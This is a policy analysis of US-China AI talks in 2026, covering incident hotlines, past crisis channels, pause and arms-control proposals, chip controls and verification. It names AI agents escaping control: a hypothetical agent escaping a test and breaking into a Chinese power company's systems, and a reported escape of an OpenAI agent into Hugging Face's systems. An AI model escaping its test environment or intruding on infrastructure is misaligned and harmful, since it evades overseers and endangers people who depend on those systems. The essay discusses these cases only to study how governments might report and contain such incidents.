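### Shenzhen and the missing November round

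On 10 November, Bessent described a broader agenda than he had in May. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

This was close to what Xi had been saying all year. He devoted one of the four parts of his Shanghai speech in July to AI safety and called for preventing "abuses and malicious use". In Washington he asked the two countries to work together to prevent misuse and to put people first, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He insisted on human control in Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen.

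The presidents were further apart when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump can reject global rules and still want an incident channel, because it doesn't limit what American companies build.

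By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round had taken place or produced any result. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention it. On 24 November, a photo caption in the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the round as due that month. The caption appeared beside Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article proposing that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Officials may have met quietly, or Washington may count the summit itself as the round, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. If the round was postponed, the delay matters because officials had left most of the hard questions for November.

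### How an incident channel would have to work

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and begins breaking into a Chinese power company's computers. The Chinese engineers see an intrusion from the United States but cannot tell whether it is an accident or an attack. A message from Washington could prevent retaliation, but only if it arrives quickly, comes from someone Beijing believes, and includes facts the engineers can check.

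| Part of the channel | What officials must settle | What they have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which incidents call for an alert | "Serious incidents", without a definition |
| Sender | Which office sends and receives alerts | Nothing |
| Content | Which facts an alert must include | Nothing |
| Response | How fast to reply, and what to do next | Nothing |
| Protection from blame | How the recipient may use an alert | Nothing |

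To define when the channel should be used, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a serious incident. Xiao would include unexpected behaviour by advanced models, major AI-enabled cyberattacks, large failures in critical infrastructure and newly discovered vulnerabilities. The OpenAI agent's escape into Hugging Face's systems would be a borderline case. The incident did not hit China, but Xiao reports that a Chinese open-source model from Z.ai helped contain it.

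TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has published a scheme for grading AI risks that could serve as a starting point. The nearest American equivalent, under a June 2026 executive order, is a test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The test is classified, so American officials could hardly share it with China.

Choosing a sender is difficult because the people who understand an incident rarely have authority to speak for their country. The American centre that tests advanced models cannot give orders to companies, and the security agencies with more power know less about how the models behave. China has a similar split between its research institutes and its ministries. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

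Those contacts would also have to hear about an incident in time. California's law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, and less time when lives are in immediate danger. Chinese operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within an hour. In the example, the Chinese government would know about the break-in long before anyone had to tell the US government about the escaped agent.

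A useful alert could be short, perhaps giving the time of the escape, the network addresses the agent used and whether its operators had stopped it. Chinese engineers could compare these details with their own records, which would make it harder for a spy agency to pass off an attack as an accident. But the sender might have to reveal an unpatched software flaw that the recipient's hackers could exploit. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in China Daily, suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited and even public information and adding more over time, instead of trying at once to negotiate exactly what each side must disclose. That would also postpone the problem of unpatched flaws.

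The recipient should immediately confirm that the alert has arrived, say when it will reply in full, and if possible avoid retaliating until then. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren want the two governments to review each incident together afterwards. A standing body would conduct these reviews, agree on definitions, and exchange routine information, so that officials would already know one another when an incident occurred.

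The most specific public Chinese proposal comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which it published in early October, cites someone close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to deal with specifics in November. The account proposes that the two governments agree on which incidents to report, how soon to report them, what information to share and what should happen when a government fails to report.

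Consequences for failing to report would deter concealment, but a government also needs some assurance that reporting honestly won't hurt it, as the incentives around disease outbreaks show. Each side could promise not to publish the other's alerts for a fixed period or use them to justify sanctions. A US president could not guarantee that later governments would keep this promise. Some Chinese analysts already fear that a later Congress or administration would use anything China disclosed against it, according to Geopolitechs. That fear is reasonable after the Cox Report, and it is a reason to start with incidents that are already public, where an alert reveals little.

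### Why China has left earlier hotlines unanswered

A telephone line between the American and Chinese presidents opened in 1998. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade the next year, Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton for almost a week. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing at a Chinese base. About twelve hours passed before a Chinese official met the American ambassador, and China held the crew for 11 days.

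The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up their own direct phone line in 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. China said the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course, while the United States said it was for spying.

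Chinese officials have given two main reasons for such refusals. One is that the United States must first behave properly. After the balloon incident, a defence ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, said that by shooting the balloon down, Washington had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation. The other is that hotlines encourage American military activity near China by making it safer. Some Chinese analysts compare a hotline to a seat belt for a driver who intends to speed. Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, said in June 2023 that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

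Outside analysts say Chinese officers and diplomats leave calls unanswered in a crisis partly because they are waiting for the leadership to decide on a position, a reason officials seldom give. The leadership, in turn, waits for facts from local commanders who may want to protect themselves. Anyone who answers before the leadership decides risks saying the wrong thing. This explanation fits silence in the first hours better than silence that lasts for days, which is more likely to be a protest.

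The seat-belt argument is the weakest of these when applied to AI because an escaped agent serves no American military purpose, though a Chinese official could still argue that a hotline would let American companies take more risks in testing. The other two reasons apply fully. Beijing could stop answering after an arms sale to Taiwan, and a Chinese agency without a clear mandate would hesitate to discuss an incident before its superiors had settled on an explanation. A ChinaFile contributor reports that critics expect China to use AI talks mainly to complain about export controls, citing its record in military communication. The contributor accepts that they may be right but notes that China agreed to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

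Scheduled contacts have worked better. Li Zuocheng, China's top general, took both calls when his American counterpart, Mark Milley, phoned in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States did not plan to attack. Godek and Elmgren use the maritime safety talks that the two militaries began in 1998 as their model. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. The record only partly supports this. The talks did not prevent the 2001 collision, and China suspended them in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024.

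A convention on nuclear accidents is a more promising model. Governments negotiated it in 1986, within months of the Chernobyl disaster, and China joined the next year. If a radioactive release from a member's civil facilities might affect other countries, the member must promptly notify them, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The convention lists the facts to report and requires each government to name a contact point. China has therefore already accepted a duty to warn other countries about dangerous accidents, under rules that apply to all members and exclude its weapons programme.

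### The UN as the main channel

Beijing has avoided presenting its talks with Washington as a substitute for wider rules. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the talks were enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo Jiakun replied that China wanted the UN to be the "main channel". Guo described the talks as part of building a stable relationship with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). This position lets China negotiate with the United States alone while still holding that rules should come from a forum where every country has a voice.

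Xi set out that principle for AI in October 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's positions. It gives every country an equal right to develop and use AI, opposes exclusive blocs and technological monopolies, and supports talks under the UN about an international body for AI. It also calls for testing systems according to their risk and keeping them under human control. A more detailed action plan followed in July 2025.

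The two countries have sometimes supported each other at the UN. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution is binding. The Trump administration has since rejected central control of AI by international bodies, so a similar exchange is less likely now.

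China also wants an institution of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that November. Asia Society still called it "proposed" shortly before the new talks with Washington began, but by September 2026 Xiao reported that it had launched in Shanghai. Xiao added that some in Washington saw it as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the AI supply chain with friendly countries. It is too early to judge whether the organisation will do more than spread Chinese technology and training. It cannot set rules for American companies unless the United States joins, which is unlikely while Trump opposes global regulation.

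The multilateral offer is partly a bid for influence, since many developing countries want access to AI and China can supply it. It also protects Beijing from the charge, which worries some Chinese analysts, that China and the United States are forming a "G2" and deciding everyone else's future. Yuyuan Tantian, for example, has called for the bilateral talks to make room for other countries' views.

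The case for including other countries in the incident channel is strong, because an escaped agent could do damage in a third country that neither Washington nor Beijing had thought to warn. China could promise, without American consent, to warn any government that a serious failure of a Chinese AI system might affect, much as it already does for nuclear accidents.

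## Where Western assumptions about shared AI risk fail, and where they hold

An incident channel leaves both countries free to build whatever AI they like. Some Western writers want far more from China, including limits on training and foreign inspectors in its data centres. They make assumptions about what Beijing would find reasonable, and China's past behaviour supports some of these assumptions better than others.

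### Four proposals and what they ask of China

Former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made an early case for AI arms control in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They proposed that Biden and Xi meet privately to discuss how each judged the risks and kept his own country's companies from exporting them. A group of Chinese and American scientists would advise the two leaders. At first China would only have had to talk, but formal negotiations would later create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

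In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any government racing to monopolise superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, should expect rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would start by spying and secretly corrupting the training, then move to open cyberattacks, and in the extreme bomb data centres. The three call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after nuclear "mutual assured destruction", and think it already exists. To keep it stable, China would have to leave its data centres vulnerable and let outsiders see enough to tell a dangerous project from ordinary commercial AI. China would also have to help keep advanced chips from terrorists and small rogue states.

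MIRI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, has drafted a treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban anyone from training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many. Only monitored sites could hold more than 16 top-end chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would also stop research that makes AI more capable, possibly for decades. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge. China would have to reveal where its chips are, admit inspectors for as long as the treaty lasted and restrict its own scientists.

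In 2026 AI companies and their employees took up the idea of slowing AI development. Anthropic wrote in June that a real pause would require "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The text quoted by SiliconANGLE calls for "an international effort" to develop these tools. Such an effort would require little more of China than joint research.

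In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. China would enter at the last stage, by accepting limits that others could verify. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the essay, according to *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

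### Does a shared danger create an interest in limits?

Kissinger and Allison base their optimism on the Cold War. Washington and Moscow were racing to build weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people, yet they found "islands of shared interests". Each told the other how it guarded its weapons, because a thief in either country could threaten both. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which reasons similarly that a treaty with real enforcement, binding every country, "should be something that China will want to see as well".

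Five researchers at Fudan University's AI governance centre disagree, writing in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". In their view, major powers treat rapid AI development as a security need, so an appeal to common danger will not slow them.

Chinese reactions to Anthropic's Mythos model support the Fudan view. A contributor to ChinaFile found both worry about China's cyber defences and new urgency to build similar tools for attack. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, took the danger seriously and wanted China to respond by catching up, saying that winning would depend on using "agents and computing power to take the lead".

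COVID-19 is the clearest warning against assuming that shared fear will make rivals cooperate, since it left the American and Chinese governments blaming each other. Kissinger and Allison don't think fear is enough either. They reject a pause in AI development because, they argue, no great power has ever given up a technology that a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

The assumption of shared risk holds better when the danger comes from a third party. China and the United States removed weapons-grade fuel from Nigeria during a trade war because neither wanted it stolen. Another contributor to ChinaFile suggests a similar project for AI, in which both countries would screen orders for synthetic DNA or add safeguards to their models. Screening would make it harder for a terrorist who got dangerous advice from a chatbot to buy the ingredients, and neither country would have to build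 weaker AI.

### Keeping safety apart from rivalry

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September talks that the two governments should discuss loss of control and the speed of AI development despite their distrust. It acknowledged that this might look like "a fool's errand" but thought it "far more foolish" not to try. This is a good argument because a country that loses control of an AI system may be the first harmed, so it gains no competitive advantage from the failure.

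Amodei's essay showed Chinese readers how hard the separation is. He wrote that the industry could slow down without giving up "the United States' lead in AI". He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). According to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

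Stan quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the essay showed once again that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". The Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was milder and warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, called Amodei's argument about China "groundless" and "hostile". He pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on slowing AI while trying to hold China back.

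Xiang describes a real contradiction, but the commerce ministry was wrong to treat the essay as evidence of American policy. Donald Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). In February he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Amodei and the White House agreed on staying ahead of China but disagreed about slowing down.

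Several Chinese critics suspect a commercial motive behind Anthropic's warnings. Xiao Qian told Global Times that Anthropic wants to protect itself from cheap Chinese open-source models. The Fudan researchers point out that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, three days before it called for a pause. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said a company gains value when people see it as "strategic infrastructure". Anthropic has these incentives, but they don't show that its warnings are false. Liu also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

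Chinese doctrine doesn't separate safety from rivalry, since the word *anquan* covers protection from both accidents and enemies. Beijing made the link explicit in 2024 when it suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. It has sometimes been more flexible, as when the September AI talks went ahead after months of accusations about copied models and threats of sanctions. In practice, therefore, safety can be kept partly separate from rivalry, most easily in narrow projects that need little political approval.

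### What chip controls do to trust

American officials have serious security reasons for restricting chips. The same chips can train a model that finds new medicines or one that hacks power stations, and a seller cannot tell which the buyer will train. The PLA openly plans to build AI into its weapons and command. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden official now at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that chips and chipmaking tools were the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape its rules.

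A lead may also help with safety. If the two countries were level, each might fear that a month of extra testing would put it behind. A country that is a year ahead can take the extra month and still lead. This argument works only if the leader uses some of its lead to be cautious, but Trump said on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says the chip controls raise an obvious question for Chinese officials: if Washington wants help with the safety of the most advanced AI while denying China the chips to build it, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" A Chinese laboratory might also wonder why it should share a method for testing powerful models with a government that is trying to stop it from having such models.

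American security agencies added to the distrust shortly before the first talks. On 3 September Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. The following week the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency issued an advisory accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models. The advisory was not a restriction, and its accusation may be right. China's commerce ministry called it groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. But a Chinese official who had argued for the talks would have found it harder to defend them that week.

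In June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off access to its two newest models for everyone who was not a US national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew the models from all customers. The Fudan researchers joked that Trump and his commerce secretary might have read the company's pause proposal closely and decided to act on it. The order also reinforced the Chinese suspicion that American talk of safety ends in exclusion, because it cited national security and sorted users by nationality.

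US export controls on chips also make verification harder. Scher and colleagues want governments to find and track AI chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building location features into them. A chip that reports its location could help inspectors check a treaty, but it would also help Washington catch smugglers who supply Chinese companies. China's internet regulator has already summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features. As long as the controls last, Beijing would have to weigh any safety benefit of such features against the help they give American enforcement.

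Washington could reduce this problem without dropping the controls if it defended them openly as a way to preserve its military advantage and stopped presenting them as part of a safety plan. Chinese officials would still object, but they would have less reason to suspect every safety proposal.

### Why disclosure may not reassure

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that openness would make the standoff they describe safer. If each government could see that most of its rival's data centres ran ordinary services, it would have no reason to attack them. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show they were not hiding missiles. They also say the threat of sabotage gives a government "leverage to demand transparency measures".

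Chinese strategists who already regard arms control as a trap would see inspection under threat of attack as proof that they were right. A list that separates dangerous data centres from harmless ones also shows an attacker where to strike. If, to use invented numbers, the United States had ten centres able to train the best models and China had two, losing one would reduce this capacity by a tenth in the United States and by half in China. Equal openness would then leave China more exposed, as it does a country with a small nuclear arsenal.

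The Fudan researchers also warn that American disclosures might not reassure China. A company could say it had slowed down but keep improving its models, because AI training "can be conducted covertly within private data centers". They add that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks, which Chinese inspectors will never see. Kissinger and Allison similarly argue that inspectors could count missiles but can't observe the important advances in AI, which happen in people's minds.

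Openness can backfire, as it did when the exchange between nuclear laboratories ended with the Chinese scientists suspected of theft in both countries. But China accepts chemical weapons inspections, which do not expose its deterrent. Disclosure therefore seems to work best when it reveals little that an attacker could use.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that an AI system examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether the owner is keeping the agreement, so that no person sees any secrets. This would help prevent leaks, but it would not settle who builds the system, a question already raised by Trump's plan to verify the biological weapons ban with AI. China would be unlikely to trust an American model, or the United States a Chinese one. Scientists from both countries would have to develop the tool together, much as Dong Ting proposes, and each government would need to test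 it on its own systems first.

### A pause between a leader and a follower

Supporters of a pause can argue that it is neutral because the same rule binds everyone and an uncontrollable AI would harm leader and follower alike. But the terms of a pause matter a great deal. The Fudan researchers think that one agreed only by companies "risks becoming a rhetorical tool in state competition".

Suppose a model's score equals the computing power (compute) used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. The leader uses 100 units of compute and the follower uses 25. Both use methods with an efficiency of one, so their models score 100 and 25. Methods become three times as efficient each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite. Combined with growth in compute, this quadruples both scores every six months, so the follower stays six months behind.

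| Rule for both countries | Leader's score after a year | Follower's score after a year |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,600 | 400 |
| No model may score above 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No model may use more than 100 units of compute; follower can buy chips | 300 | 300 |
| Same compute limit; follower cannot get more chips | 300 | 75 |

A limit on capability favours the follower, which catches up in six months while the leader waits. A limit on compute has the same result if the follower can buy enough chips. If it cannot, its score stays at a quarter of the leader's. Since only better methods now raise the scores, the follower goes from six months behind to about 15.

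Trump's complaint that a slowdown helps China fits the second and third rows of the table, and the Chinese complaint about containment fits the last row. The Chinese reading was reasonable because Amodei combined a slower pace with tighter chip controls, although he didn't propose the exact limit in that row.

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" but think the treaty is worth it. They estimated in 2025 that if the US paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Their treaty also bans research, because a limit on compute is not enough. In their example, even if nobody could use more than 25 units of compute, better methods would let both countries reach a score of 100 in about 15 months.

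China might accept an unequal pause in some circumstances. It signed the nuclear test ban although the treaty froze a large American lead in test data. But the United States had already stopped testing, and China would have been the only recognised nuclear power to refuse. Neither condition exists for AI. On the day of his September summit with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) interpreted this as continued opposition to guardrails. Xi would lose nothing by refusing a pause that Trump also rejects.

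Some Americans have proposed preparing for a pause without agreeing to one. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US and Chinese governments use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid progress and to prepare verification measures. China could take part without giving up its right to catch up. The two sides would still face the harder question of where each should stop, but they would have a better idea of what they could verify.

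### Can two powers decide for everyone?

In 2023 Kissinger and Allison counted "just two AI superpowers", because only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing power to train the most advanced models. Two governments can also agree faster than 190, and waiting for everyone is risky. India's refusal to join the nuclear test ban treaty helped keep it from taking effect. Scher and colleagues would start with China and the United States for similar reasons, but they don't think two are enough, because the next country might catch up within a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring others in by offering access to AI infrastructure, or to pressure them with sanctions.

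The Fudan researchers object that thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups also develop AI, and that no pause could cover them all. This exaggerates the immediate problem, because few of these groups can afford the chips to train a leading model. But the problem will grow. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a training run that costs $900 million today will cost $100 million in two years. European governments are another obstacle. According to Hsiao, they said in September that halting AI was not an option.

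In public, Beijing objects on grounds of fairness as much as coverage. Guo Jiakun wants the UN to be the main channel, and Cai Cuihong opposes a closed club of technological powers. China is more flexible about such clubs when it is a member. It accepted its privileged place as one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it made its promise about nuclear launch with Washington alone. The assumption therefore holds for promises that bind only the two countries. It fails for a plan like MIRI's, in which they would police everyone else, because China would have to impose on developing countries the kind of technology controls it has opposed since the 1990s.

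### Is China's cooperation tactical?

Critics of engagement have a simpler explanation for Chinese statements about AI risk. According to the ChinaFile contributor who suggested the DNA screening, they say Beijing has long hidden its real aims in arms control and will use the talks as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls. The pause example strengthens this charge, because a ceiling on capability benefits a country that is behind. A Chinese government that cared nothing about safety would still have reason to praise limits.

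The quotations that MIRI collected allow a partial test. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos against "reckless competition" among countries. In Shanghai in 2026, Xi spoke about loss of control. More recently the minister of state security, whose job is to protect the Party rather than win over foreigners, called for a faster start on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. Officials in such different positions, speaking over three years, were probably not saying these things just for one negotiation. But none of these statements required China to give anything up, and the minister may have been thinking partly of threats to Party rule.

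China's response to Amodei's essay also counts against a careful Chinese plot to slow the Americans down. A government with that aim might have praised his call for a slowdown, ignored the passages on chips and urged American companies to begin at once. Instead, two ministries attacked the essay. They seem to have cared more about China's standing and access to technology than about slowing the United States, though this does not prove that they fear AI.

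A rival's motives matter less for an incident alert than for a limit on training. An alert is useful if its facts are true, whatever the sender's reasons, and the recipient can check many of those facts. But a secret violation of a training limit could give the cheat a large advantage. The charge that cooperation is tactical is therefore a good reason to demand strong verification before any treaty like MIRI's, but it doesn't justify refusing a hotline.

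China could weaken the charge by accepting a visible loss. If a Chinese regulator delayed a popular open-weight model because tests had found dangerous hacking skills, the developer would lose users to its rivals and Beijing would lose some of the influence it gains by giving AI away.
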